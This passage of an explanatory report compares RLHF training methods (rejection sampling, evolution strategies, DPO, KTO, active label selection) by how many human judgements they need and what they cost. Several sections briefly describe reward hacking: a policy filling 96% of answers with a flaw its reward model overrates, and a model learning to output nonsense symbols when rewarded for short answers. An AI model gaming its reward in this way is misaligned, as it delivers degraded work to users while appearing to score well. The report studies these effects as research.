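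Best-of-n sampling can make no answer more than n times as likely, which limits the damage from errors in the reward model. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated a flaw found in one answer in a thousand. The best policy under a weak KL penalty gave flawed answers 96% of the time, while best-of-16 would give them at most 1.6% of the time.

The drawback of best-of-16 is that every question needs 16 rollouts and 16 scores for as long as the model is in use. Answering a billion questions takes 16 billion of each. A reward model can supply that many scores, but no human workforce could. Lambert reports that the "Pro" versions of some chat products use related techniques.

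Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this extra computation during training instead. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. With 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, 1,024 scores produce 64 training examples. Imitation doesn't require answers from the current policy, so developers can store the examples and train on them again. If the reward model changes, they can rescore the old answers and choose again.

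This method discards 15 of every 16 answers, while RLOO also learns from the bad ones. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with a version of rejection sampling called RAFT. Averaged over three tests, RLOO with two answers per prompt won 61.3% of comparisons, while RAFT with four won 59.5%. RLOO was also less affected when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. A scoring error can make RAFT imitate the wrong answer, but it only changes how much weight RLOO gives each answer.

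Rejection sampling allows an easy check on the reward model. Lambert suggests training a second policy on answers picked at random from the same pool. If the policy trained on the answers the reward model scored highest is no better than this second one, the reward model is not providing a useful signal.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies vary the model's parameters instead of its answers, and they need no gradients. Each update has three steps:

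1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise εᵢ to the parameters of each.
2. Let every copy answer the training prompts, and give each copy a total score.
3. Move the original parameters θ towards the noise that scored well: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here α is the step size and Zᵢ is copy i's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The method uses much less memory than ordinary training because it runs the model without computing gradients through it.

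Random search can work with billions of parameters, though researchers long assumed it would be hopeless at that scale. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made it work with only 30 randomly altered copies of the model. They trained seven language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given the same number of scored answers, evolution strategies improved accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. In most cases, evolution strategies matched the final results of PPO and GRPO with less than a fifth of the scored answers.

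This would greatly improve rollout efficiency, but human scoring would still be unaffordable. If all 30 copies answered all 200 training questions, each update used 6,000 scores, and the 500 updates used 3 million. A fifth of that is 600,000 scores, which would cost $780,000 at $1.30 each.

The advantage of evolution strategies may also be smaller than it looks. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks. After 300 updates, evolution strategies led GRPO on every task, but by only 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. On Countdown, they scored 78.6% and GRPO scored 74.5%.

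Hoy and colleagues also found that evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 times as far as GRPO did. Most of this movement was a random walk in directions that did not affect performance on the task. Their theory predicts a distance of α√(dT/N) after T updates of a model with d parameters. With their settings and 4 billion parameters, this gives about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, which matches the measured distances.

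Such wandering can damage other skills. When the researchers trained a model on the four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Evolution strategies did better on reward hacking. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, it sometimes learned to output nonsense symbols under GRPO with little or no KL penalty, but not under evolution strategies. All these experiments used rewards computed by programs, so they don't show how evolution strategies would behave with a reward model trained on human labels.

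### Methods for expensive evaluations

RLOO, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies use each score briefly and then discard it. Other methods keep their old data.

An off-policy actor-critic stores every step the policy has taken in a replay buffer. Its critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. It learns by moving this estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

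where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. This target is valid whichever policy took the original step, so experience from early in training remains useful.

With a learned reward, however, each new round of labels changes the reward model and makes every stored r out of date. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021 and tested on simulated robots, recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, which requires no human labels or new movements. Kaufmann and colleagues credit such relabelling with helping methods that use this kind of critic work in RLHF, and note that replay buffers can greatly reduce the new experience a policy needs. PEBBLE therefore suits tasks in which labels and rollouts are both expensive but the reward model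 takes little compute to run.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation goes further and asks for one human comparison per update. It suits problems with only a few settings to adjust, such as a car's suspension, where a driver can tell which of two rides is more comfortable but can't write a formula for comfort. If f(x) is the unknown quality of settings x, the model assumes that

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = Φ( (f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / (√2 · σ) )

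where σ measures how inconsistent people are and Φ converts the gap into a probability, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates f and its own uncertainty at every point, learns from all the comparisons so far. An acquisition function then selects the most useful pair to ask about next.

The Gaussian process takes the place of a reward model and uses labels very efficiently, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons take about a thousand times as much computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested the method on a standard mathematical function that supplied the answers in place of a person. With two variables, the method processed an average of 850 comparisons in ten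 hours. With ten variables it ran out of memory after 650, and with 50 it was not feasible. A language model has billions of parameters, so the method can't train one directly, though it could help choose a few training settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty.

### How many scores each method uses

The table assumes 64 prompts and 16 answers per prompt where a method allows it.

| Method | Scores per update | Reuse of old outputs | Price of a score it suits |
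|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1,024 | None in basic form | Almost zero |
| PPO | 1,024 | A few steps per batch | Almost zero |
| GRPO | 1,024 | A few steps per batch | Almost zero |
| Best-of-16 | No update; 16 per question answered | None | Almost zero, indefinitely |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 1,024 for 64 training examples | Yes | Low |
| Evolution strategies | About 6,000 (Qiu and colleagues' puzzle) | None | Almost zero |
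| Off-policy actor-critic (PEBBLE) | Often about one new step, plus rescoring of old ones | Yes, all of them | Low, but rollouts can be expensive |
| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | One comparison | Yes, all of them | High, with few settings to adjust |

### Do costly labels call for a sample-efficient optimiser?

Once a reward model exists, an optimiser that needs fewer rollouts usually saves little money. The small chatbot run priced earlier spent $6,500 on human comparisons and $526 on computing. Halving the number of rollouts would save at most $263, less than 4% of the total, while halving the number of labels would save $3,250. The developer should therefore look for savings in labelling and choose the optimiser for other reasons.

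The choice of optimiser depends partly on how well it handles a changing reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, but developers who collect labels in rounds replace the reward model during training. RLOO and GRPO calculate a new baseline from every batch, so they adjust immediately. PPO's critic has learned to predict the old reward model's scores and needs time to learn the new ones.

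The optimiser must also work with a reward that is partly wrong. It can raise the labelling cost by quickly moving the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data, because people then have to label new outputs sooner. The number of rollouts it uses does not affect this cost. Since KL values are not directly comparable between optimisers, a developer should compare the peak output quality each policy reaches, as judged by people.

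RLOO, or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, is a sensible first choice when the reward model is noisy and a critic would be hard to fit in memory. PPO is worth the extra memory and computing if its critic makes training noticeably steadier.

Without a reward model, every rollout needs a human label, so an optimiser that halves the number of rollouts also halves the cost of labelling.

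It is also correct when rollouts are slow to collect, even if a reward model scores them almost instantly. If a robot takes a minute for each attempt, a batch of 1,024 takes 17 hours, and 1,000 updates take nearly two years. Reusing old experience, as PEBBLE does, is then essential. Chen and colleagues also describe learning a model of the environment and planning with it, which in theory can achieve the best possible sample efficiency but needs more memory and computation.

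The same problem can arise when language models work as agents. If a coding task takes an hour, a batch of 1,024 attempts uses 1,024 hours of running time, even before scoring. The developer would like to reuse those attempts many times, but GRPO's collapse under heavy reuse shows that this is not yet safe with the standard optimisers.

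## Does training directly on comparisons, with no reward model, save judgements?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to reach the same goal as RLHF. It saves a lot of computing because it needs no sampling during training, but it usually doesn't save human judgements. In most experiments that gave both methods the same labels, the one with a reward model produced the better policy.

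### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Written out in full, this is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. To see why no policy can do better, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the expected reward minus the penalty comes to

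β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every answer the model could possibly write. DPO avoids this by turning the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If a person preferred A to B, the probability of that choice is therefore

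P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

m = β × [ log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) ]

DPO adjusts the policy to minimise −log P, the same loss used to train a reward model, but with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's score.

Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers are 100 tokens long. Before training, π equals π₀, so m is 0 and P is 50%. If training makes each token of A 5% more probable and each token of B 5% less probable, m rises to 1 and P to 73%. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − P, so a pair has little further effect once P is close to 100%. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

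### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO trains one network and runs one other, the original policy. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes about 126 gigabytes of memory for 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 252 for PPO and 140 for REINFORCE. A developer can also collect all the answers in advance and reuse datasets that others have published. If the answers came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred ones, so that π₀ resembles the model that produced them.

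DPO's saving on computing is small when labels are expensive. Even if DPO eliminated the $526 computing bill for the small chatbot run priced earlier, the money would buy only about 405 comparisons on top of the original 5,000. If DPO needs over 8% more labels to reach the same quality, it costs more overall.

DPO also gives up an accurate way to score new answers without more human judgements. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward, β log(π/π₀), for anything it might write, but Razin and colleagues found that such implicit rewards generalise worse than a separate reward model, especially to unfamiliar kinds of answer. Swamy and colleagues used both kinds of reward to pick the best of several answers from a DPO policy. The implicit reward improved the results, but the separate reward model ranked the answers considerably better.

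### Why the two routes should give the same result

Under ideal conditions, training directly on comparisons needs as many labels as training a reward model first. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same policy from the same comparisons if training finds the exact optimum, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and the policy network can represent the best policy. This holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. Both methods find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and writing those scores as log-probabilities doesn't change which ones fit best.

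In practice, networks don't reach the exact optimum, and some functions take more examples to learn than others. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists.

Suppose answers have two words, and people care only whether the second word is polite. A polite answer earns a reward of 1, any other earns 0, and β is 1. The original policy starts with word A or word B equally often. It follows A with a polite word 90% of the time, but B only 10% of the time. A reward model only has to learn to check the second word. The best policy must also start with A 68% of the time, because A usually leads to a polite ending. Training the policy directly therefore means using the comparisons to learn how each first word affects the likely ending, as well as what people prefer. In an answer of hundreds of tokens, these indirect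 effects occur throughout.

### How many more labels could DPO need?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculated the effect for simple models in which the reward depends on d_R adjustable numbers and the policy on d_P. With n comparisons, the loss in quality is on the order of

Reward-model route: √(d_R/n)

DPO: d_P/(βn)

plus a loss due to the KL penalty itself. DPO's error falls faster as n grows, which seems to favour it when labels are plentiful. If both dimensions equal d, the two expressions cross at n = d/β², or 10,000 comparisons for d = 100 and β = 0.1. But a fixed β leaves a loss that more labels can't remove, and reducing β makes DPO's error larger. The best compromise gives DPO an error of about √(d_P/n). If the policy has four times as many dimensions as the reward, DPO then needs about four times as many labels for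 the same guarantee.

A gap can exist even when the dimensions are equal. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied two-token answers whose reward depends on only k of d features. The squared error of a suitable reward model is at most on the order of k log d / n, while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. They cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, d/n is about three times k log d / n.

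That does not imply that DPO will need three times as many labels. The better rate is for a method that assumes only a few features matter and searches for the best small set, which is rarely practical. The guarantee for a practical version is only √(k log d / n), which falls more slowly than d/n and so is weaker once n is large. The lower bound for DPO also holds only when n is at least about d². The reason for the gap, that a simple reward can require a complicated policy, does carry over to real models.

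### When one of the networks is too limited

Shi and colleagues also asked what happens when labels are unlimited but a network can't represent what it is supposed to learn. Here RLHF means the method that uses a reward model.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

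A weak policy network hurts DPO more than RLHF. DPO picks the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may not be the one that earns the highest reward, while RLHF first learns the reward correctly and then finds the best policy the network can represent. A weak reward model hurts RLHF more, because its errors pass into the policy and collecting more labels will not correct them.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than an online form of DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak, as the theory predicts. With both weakened, RLHF did worse, probably because its reward model was more limited than the policy.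 In the tests with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward, so those tests give little evidence about how many labels it takes to learn a reward model.

### Experiments with the same labels

*DDO-RM* (2026), which introduces another reward-model method, cautions that comparing such methods with DPO is not like for like, because DPO has no reward model. It recommends comparing them with PPO instead, using the same reward model and the same number of generated answers. That is the right way to test an optimiser, but a developer short of human judgements needs a comparison in which each method gets the same number of human labels, even if the amount of computing differs.

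In an early test of this kind at Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*) used four public datasets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled all the comparisons and served as the judge. The researchers used these labels either to train a 770-million-parameter policy directly or to train a preference model of the same size, which then judged new answers from the policy. Both versions used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss, so they differed only in where the answers came from.

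The online version, which used new answers, had a higher peak win rate than the offline version on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning does not explain the result.

To find the cause, they saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This hardly helped, except on the general chat data. Training on new pairs written by the much better final policy hardly helped either. Preference models picked the winner more accurately than offline policies did (70% to 90% on training data, compared with at most about 70%), but among the offline policies, higher accuracy was not associated with better writing. Online policies were no better than chance at picking winners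 in the original data, yet they wrote the best answers.

The DPO formula helps explain this result. The loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. In Tang and colleagues' offline runs, the preferred answers did become less probable. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which the comparisons may not cover. Offline training improved when the labelled answers resembled those of the starting policy.

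Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is crucial. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation tests, in which a reward model added 10 to 12 percentage points to the win rate, cast doubt on whether that is the full explanation. Generating answers to nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, and a second pass over the human comparisons did not close the gap. But when they trained a finished DPO policy further on its own answers, ranked by a reward model that had learned from the same comparisons, it improved again, so the labels still contained useful information that DPO had not extracted.

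They also ran a version in which all the labelled answers came from the starting policy and GPT-4o picked the winners. A first round of training with the reward model was then only about as good as ordinary DPO, but a further round starting from the DPO policy still produced an improvement. Much of DPO's disadvantage may therefore disappear if people judge the model's own answers, at least until training moves the policy away from the one that wrote them.

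*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) separated the effect of the reward model from that of new answers. The study used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, relabelled by a 7-billion-parameter model. Three rounds of DPO with a reward model's labels beat ordinary DPO at both sizes. The reward model also estimated the true preference probabilities better than the DPO policy did.

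Their own method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the comparisons and uses its estimates to soften the original labels, without generating new answers. If a person chose A but the reward model estimates a 70% chance of that choice, the policy can train towards 70% instead of 100%. One careless choice then has less influence, because the reward model has learned from many similar pairs. DP3O did about as well as the repeated rounds, with about 42% less training time. So part of the benefit of a reward model comes from smoothing the labels, which doesn't require scoring new answers.

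Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model either as a reward model or with DPO, varying the number of labelled comparisons from 1,000 to 9,000, and measured how well each recovered the preferences. The reward model's advantage appeared as labels became scarcer. In Swamy and colleagues' tests, however, the gap was steady. They expect it to vanish with enough data, but it remained even when they used the whole summarisation dataset.

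Some of these results probably make reward models look better than they are. In experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, a language model trained to predict preferences supplied the labels, so a smaller model of the same type was well suited to imitating it. People may be harder to imitate, but Swamy and colleagues still found a large gap in their main test, which used human comparisons.

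Rafailov and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2023. In their tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and was at least as good at summarisation and dialogue. Shi and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the sentiment test was weak, which would put that test in the top right cell of their table. They also cite later comparisons in which PPO beat DPO when PPO had a good reward model.

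### Online DPO needs a judge again

The DPO loss can also be used with new data. In online DPO, the current policy writes two or more answers, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on the new pair. This should help when neither the policy network nor the reward model is adequate, because the judge labels answers the policy actually gives. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can beat both other routes when the two networks are equally limited. Online DPO can't make up for a policy network that is too weak to use a good reward model.

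If the judge is a person, every new pair costs money. Tang and colleagues' online runs took 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, or 128,000 comparisons, which would cost $166,400 at $1.30 each. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 answers for each prompt, and even people who never made mistakes would need 36 comparisons to find the best and worst, at a cost of $47 per prompt. In both studies a learned model did the judging, so the developer paid for human labels only once. Fresh answers don't remove the need for a reward model either, because Asghari and colleagues' version without one was not competitive.

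With DPO, people can at least take their time judging answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that DPO can learn from older answers, while GRPO needs answers from the current policy. It also describes a semi-online version of DPO, which updates the model that writes the answers only after a set number of steps. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a short delay does little harm. Performance dropped when they shuffled their online data heavily, but not when they shuffled it slightly.

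### Learning from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but most users of a product see only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single answers that somebody has marked as good or bad. Its name, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO gives each answer a value:

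Good answer: λ_D × σ( β(s − z) )

Bad answer: λ_U × σ( β(z − s) )

Here s is log(π/π₀) for the answer, z is the policy's KL divergence from π₀, and σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training raises these values, making good answers more probable and bad answers less probable relative to the reference point z. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split n comparisons into n good answers and n bad ones, then used them to train models with KTO. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although the split data no longer showed which answers had been paired. It could also match DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good answers. The results for small models are weak evidence, because in the researchers' comparison of earlier methods, preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning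 at 7 billion parameters or below.

Splitting each comparison into two examples doesn't save any human work. The 2n examples came from n judgements, and rating the same answers one at a time would take 2n judgements. If a single rating took half as long as a comparison, the two methods would cost the same. KTO saves money when the ratings are a by-product of use, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. It can't correct a bias in the ratings, or make them useful if they are uninformative, like those at eBay.

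### Choosing a route for a fixed set of labels

For a general-purpose assistant, a few thousand expensive comparisons are usually better used to train a reward model than to train the policy directly. The answers are long, so the policy is harder to learn than the reward, and the extra computing costs little compared with the labels. DPO is more attractive when the answers are very short, or when the only affordable reward model is much weaker than the policy. It also suits a developer who can have people judge the current model's answers and plans only one round of training.

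Developers can combine the two methods by running DPO first, then training a reward model on the same comparisons and using it to rank the new policy's answers for another round of training. To check whether that round helped, people can compare 500 pairs of answers from the policies before and after that round. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 60–40 split would clearly differ from chance. At $1.30 per comparison, the check costs only $650.

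## When should people be asked, and about which outputs?

Developers usually do best when they collect comparisons in rounds, each on answers from a recent version of the model. Choosing which answers people compare can save many more labels, but several selection methods have done no better than picking pairs at random. The largest measured saving, about tenfold, came from a method that combined fresh answers, a reward model and careful selection, but a simulated rater provided the labels.

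### Why labels go stale

A label stays true as the policy changes, but it becomes less informative about what the policy now writes. In the earlier example, a flaw that the reward model overrates rose from one answer in a thousand to 96% of answers. A comparison can expose the reward model's mistake only if one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't. The table shows how often that happens.

| Source of the two answers | Comparisons in 1,000 that test the flaw |
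|---|---|
| Both from the original policy | 2 |
| Both from the trained policy | About 80 |
| One from each | About 960 |

For this flaw, one comparison between two new answers is worth about 40 comparisons between old ones. Comparing a new answer with an old one is better still, but it doesn't show which of the new policy's own answers is best.

### Offline, online and batched collection

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of timing the labels. In offline collection, people judged only the original model's outputs, before training. In online collection, they also judged the current policy's outputs throughout the run. Before rollout n, the online system needed

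l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final number and T is 2 million rollouts. Halfway through the run, it had collected three quarters of the labels that followed N₀. PPO paused whenever the labellers fell behind, and the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them. It retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting afresh and using all the labels so far.

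| Task | Labels for each policy | How often people preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful text | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

(The main text of the paper gives 71% for Reddit summaries, while its table of results gives 64%.)

Collecting labels online rather than offline made no real difference to style. It seemed to matter for summaries, where the offline model often got facts wrong, but the evidence is weak because results varied a lot between training runs. In the same evaluation, people preferred the Reddit policy trained on 30,000 online labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%. The extra labels probably did no harm, so chance can produce gaps nearly as large as the one between online and offline collection.

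Even so, Ziegler and colleagues decided against fully online collection. Labelling, reward-model training and PPO all ran together, so a bug in one broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. Quality control was also harder. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The test questions used the original model's outputs, so they resembled the real questions less and less as the policy changed. The researchers blame these difficulties for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

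In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated outputs from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the new outputs. The trainers of the virtual dogs had similarly judged each step against what they expected.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended batched collection instead, which repeats the whole pipeline in rounds. In each round, people first label the latest policy's outputs, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Rounds can last long enough for proper quality checks, and developers can work on one part of the system at a time.

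Meta collected labels in this way for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model, collecting comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of tuning. At $1.30 each, the comparisons would have cost $1.8 million. The true cost was probably higher, since annotators also had to write prompts and the conversations averaged about four turns.

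DPO sometimes works better with answers from other sources than with fresh answers from the model being trained. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that Phi-2, a small language model, got worse after training on comparisons of its own answers and improved after training on comparisons of answers from elsewhere. The quality and diversity of the answers also matter. If a model rarely writes a good answer, people will mostly choose between bad ones.

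### What makes a comparison informative?

A person's choice between two outputs can be hard to predict and still teach the reward model nothing. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and the model's two answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." These mean the same thing, so nobody can predict which one a person will pick.

Suppose a developer has trained 100 reward models on the same labels. For this pair, all 100 predict a 50% chance that the first answer wins. For a second pair, half of them predict 95% and the other half 5%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but a label on the second pair would show which half is probably right. The expected information from a label is

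H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where p is one reward model's prediction and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. This comes to 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second, out of a possible 1. The variance of the predictions is a simpler measure that also separates the two pairs.

A single reward model makes only one prediction per pair, so it can't tell these cases apart. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%, as an approximation. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on the Swiss tournaments used in chess. It pairs items at random in the first round, then favours pairs with a high p(1 − p) and drops those whose outcome is nearly certain.

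In a simulation with 100 items, each with a hidden value, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual method, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to do better, so Swiss InfoGain saved about 86% of the comparisons.

The saving may not carry over to language models. With 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears about 50 times, and comparing near-equal items repeatedly is useful when the aim is to rank a fixed list. In fine-tuning, people usually see an answer once, and the reward model has to generalise to other answers. A rule based on p(1 − p) would give top priority to near-equal pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would probably teach the reward model little about other answers.

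Choosing a whole batch at once creates another problem, because the most uncertain pairs may all test the same thing. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with experimental design. They describe each pair by a list of numbers, x, which is the difference between the two outputs' features. The uncertainty about a new pair is then proportional to

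√( xᵀ V⁻¹ x ), with V = λI + the sum of xxᵀ over all pairs asked about so far

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose λ is 1 and people have compared 99 pairs that all differ by one unit in the same feature. The uncertainty about another such pair has fallen from 1 to 0.1, but it is still 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in a different feature.

V depends on which pairs people see, not on their answers, so the algorithm can add a pair to V as soon as it has chosen it, recalculate the uncertainties and choose the next one. It can plan the whole batch before anyone has answered, and many people can then work on the batch in parallel. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is only roughly true of a language model.

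### Optimism bonuses

Selection can only choose among answers that the policy generates. An optimism bonus changes those answers by training the policy as if answers of uncertain quality were somewhat better than currently estimated. If such an answer turns out to be good, the policy has found an improvement. If it is bad, labelling will show this and the bonus will shrink.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) base the bonus on the same uncertainty formula, with features from the language model's hidden representations. They tested their method, DEPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a reward model supplying the preferences. DEPO's final win rate was 74.1% on prompts like those used in training and 92.8% on general prompts, compared with 72.5% and 91.2% for DPO without a bonus.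 Two earlier bonus methods, XPO and POPO, scored in between.

These gains are small and depend on the weight given to the bonus. Doubling the weight reduced the win rate on general prompts to 89.6%, below that of plain DPO. If people supplied the labels, trying several weights could cost more than the bonus saves, since each run would need labels for its own outputs.

A bonus can also lead a method to collect the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. An existing method, VPO, measures uncertainty relative to a fixed reference, which in this example is A. If nobody has judged A yet, B and C both look uncertain, so the policy favours them. Both answers in each comparison come from the policy, so people keep comparing B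 with C and learn nothing about A.

Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays much worse than the best policy for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 comparisons.

Always comparing the policy's answer with one from the original model does not reliably solve the problem, because if the original model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins and people never compare two good answers. Li and Yan propose drawing one answer from the current policy and one from the version just before it, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simple bandit setting. The DEPO experiments offer some practical support for avoiding the original model. Results were worse when one answer came from that model and the other from the previous round's policy than when both came from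 the current policy.

A policy may explore enough without an exploration bonus. In greedy training, the policy maximises the current reward model's score, subject to the KL penalty. Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that the total loss from wrongly identifying the best answer stays below a fixed limit under this method, however long training lasts. The proof assumes that the best answer is better than every other by some minimum margin, and that the set of possible reward models includes the true one.

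The KL penalty makes this possible because it stops any answer from disappearing. If rewards lie between −B and B, an answer keeps at least e^(−2B/β) of its original probability. With B and β both at 1, that is 14%. With β at 0.1, it is about two billionths, so a bad early estimate could keep a good answer from being sampled for a very long time. Greedy training is therefore safest when the penalty is fairly strong and the original model already gives good answers reasonably often.

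### When random choice does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO. Their method first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and a range of AI judges, from a small classifier to GPT-5.

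Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing, labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was protecting against failed runs. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities, with an average loss of 10 to 12 points on standard tests. With active selection, the average hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

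Extra computing would be worthwhile if it saved enough human work, as *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues in proposing another selection method. But the paper also reports that an earlier active method, on which Oh and colleagues modelled theirs, did worse than random selection on Llama 2, though it did well on Gemma. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which relied on DPO's implicit reward. That reward generalises less well than a separate reward model, so a rule with a better measure of uncertainty might have done better.

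*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote answers, an ensemble estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two answers for an AI judge. The researchers then used the labelled pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100.

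| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that might be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no judge (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

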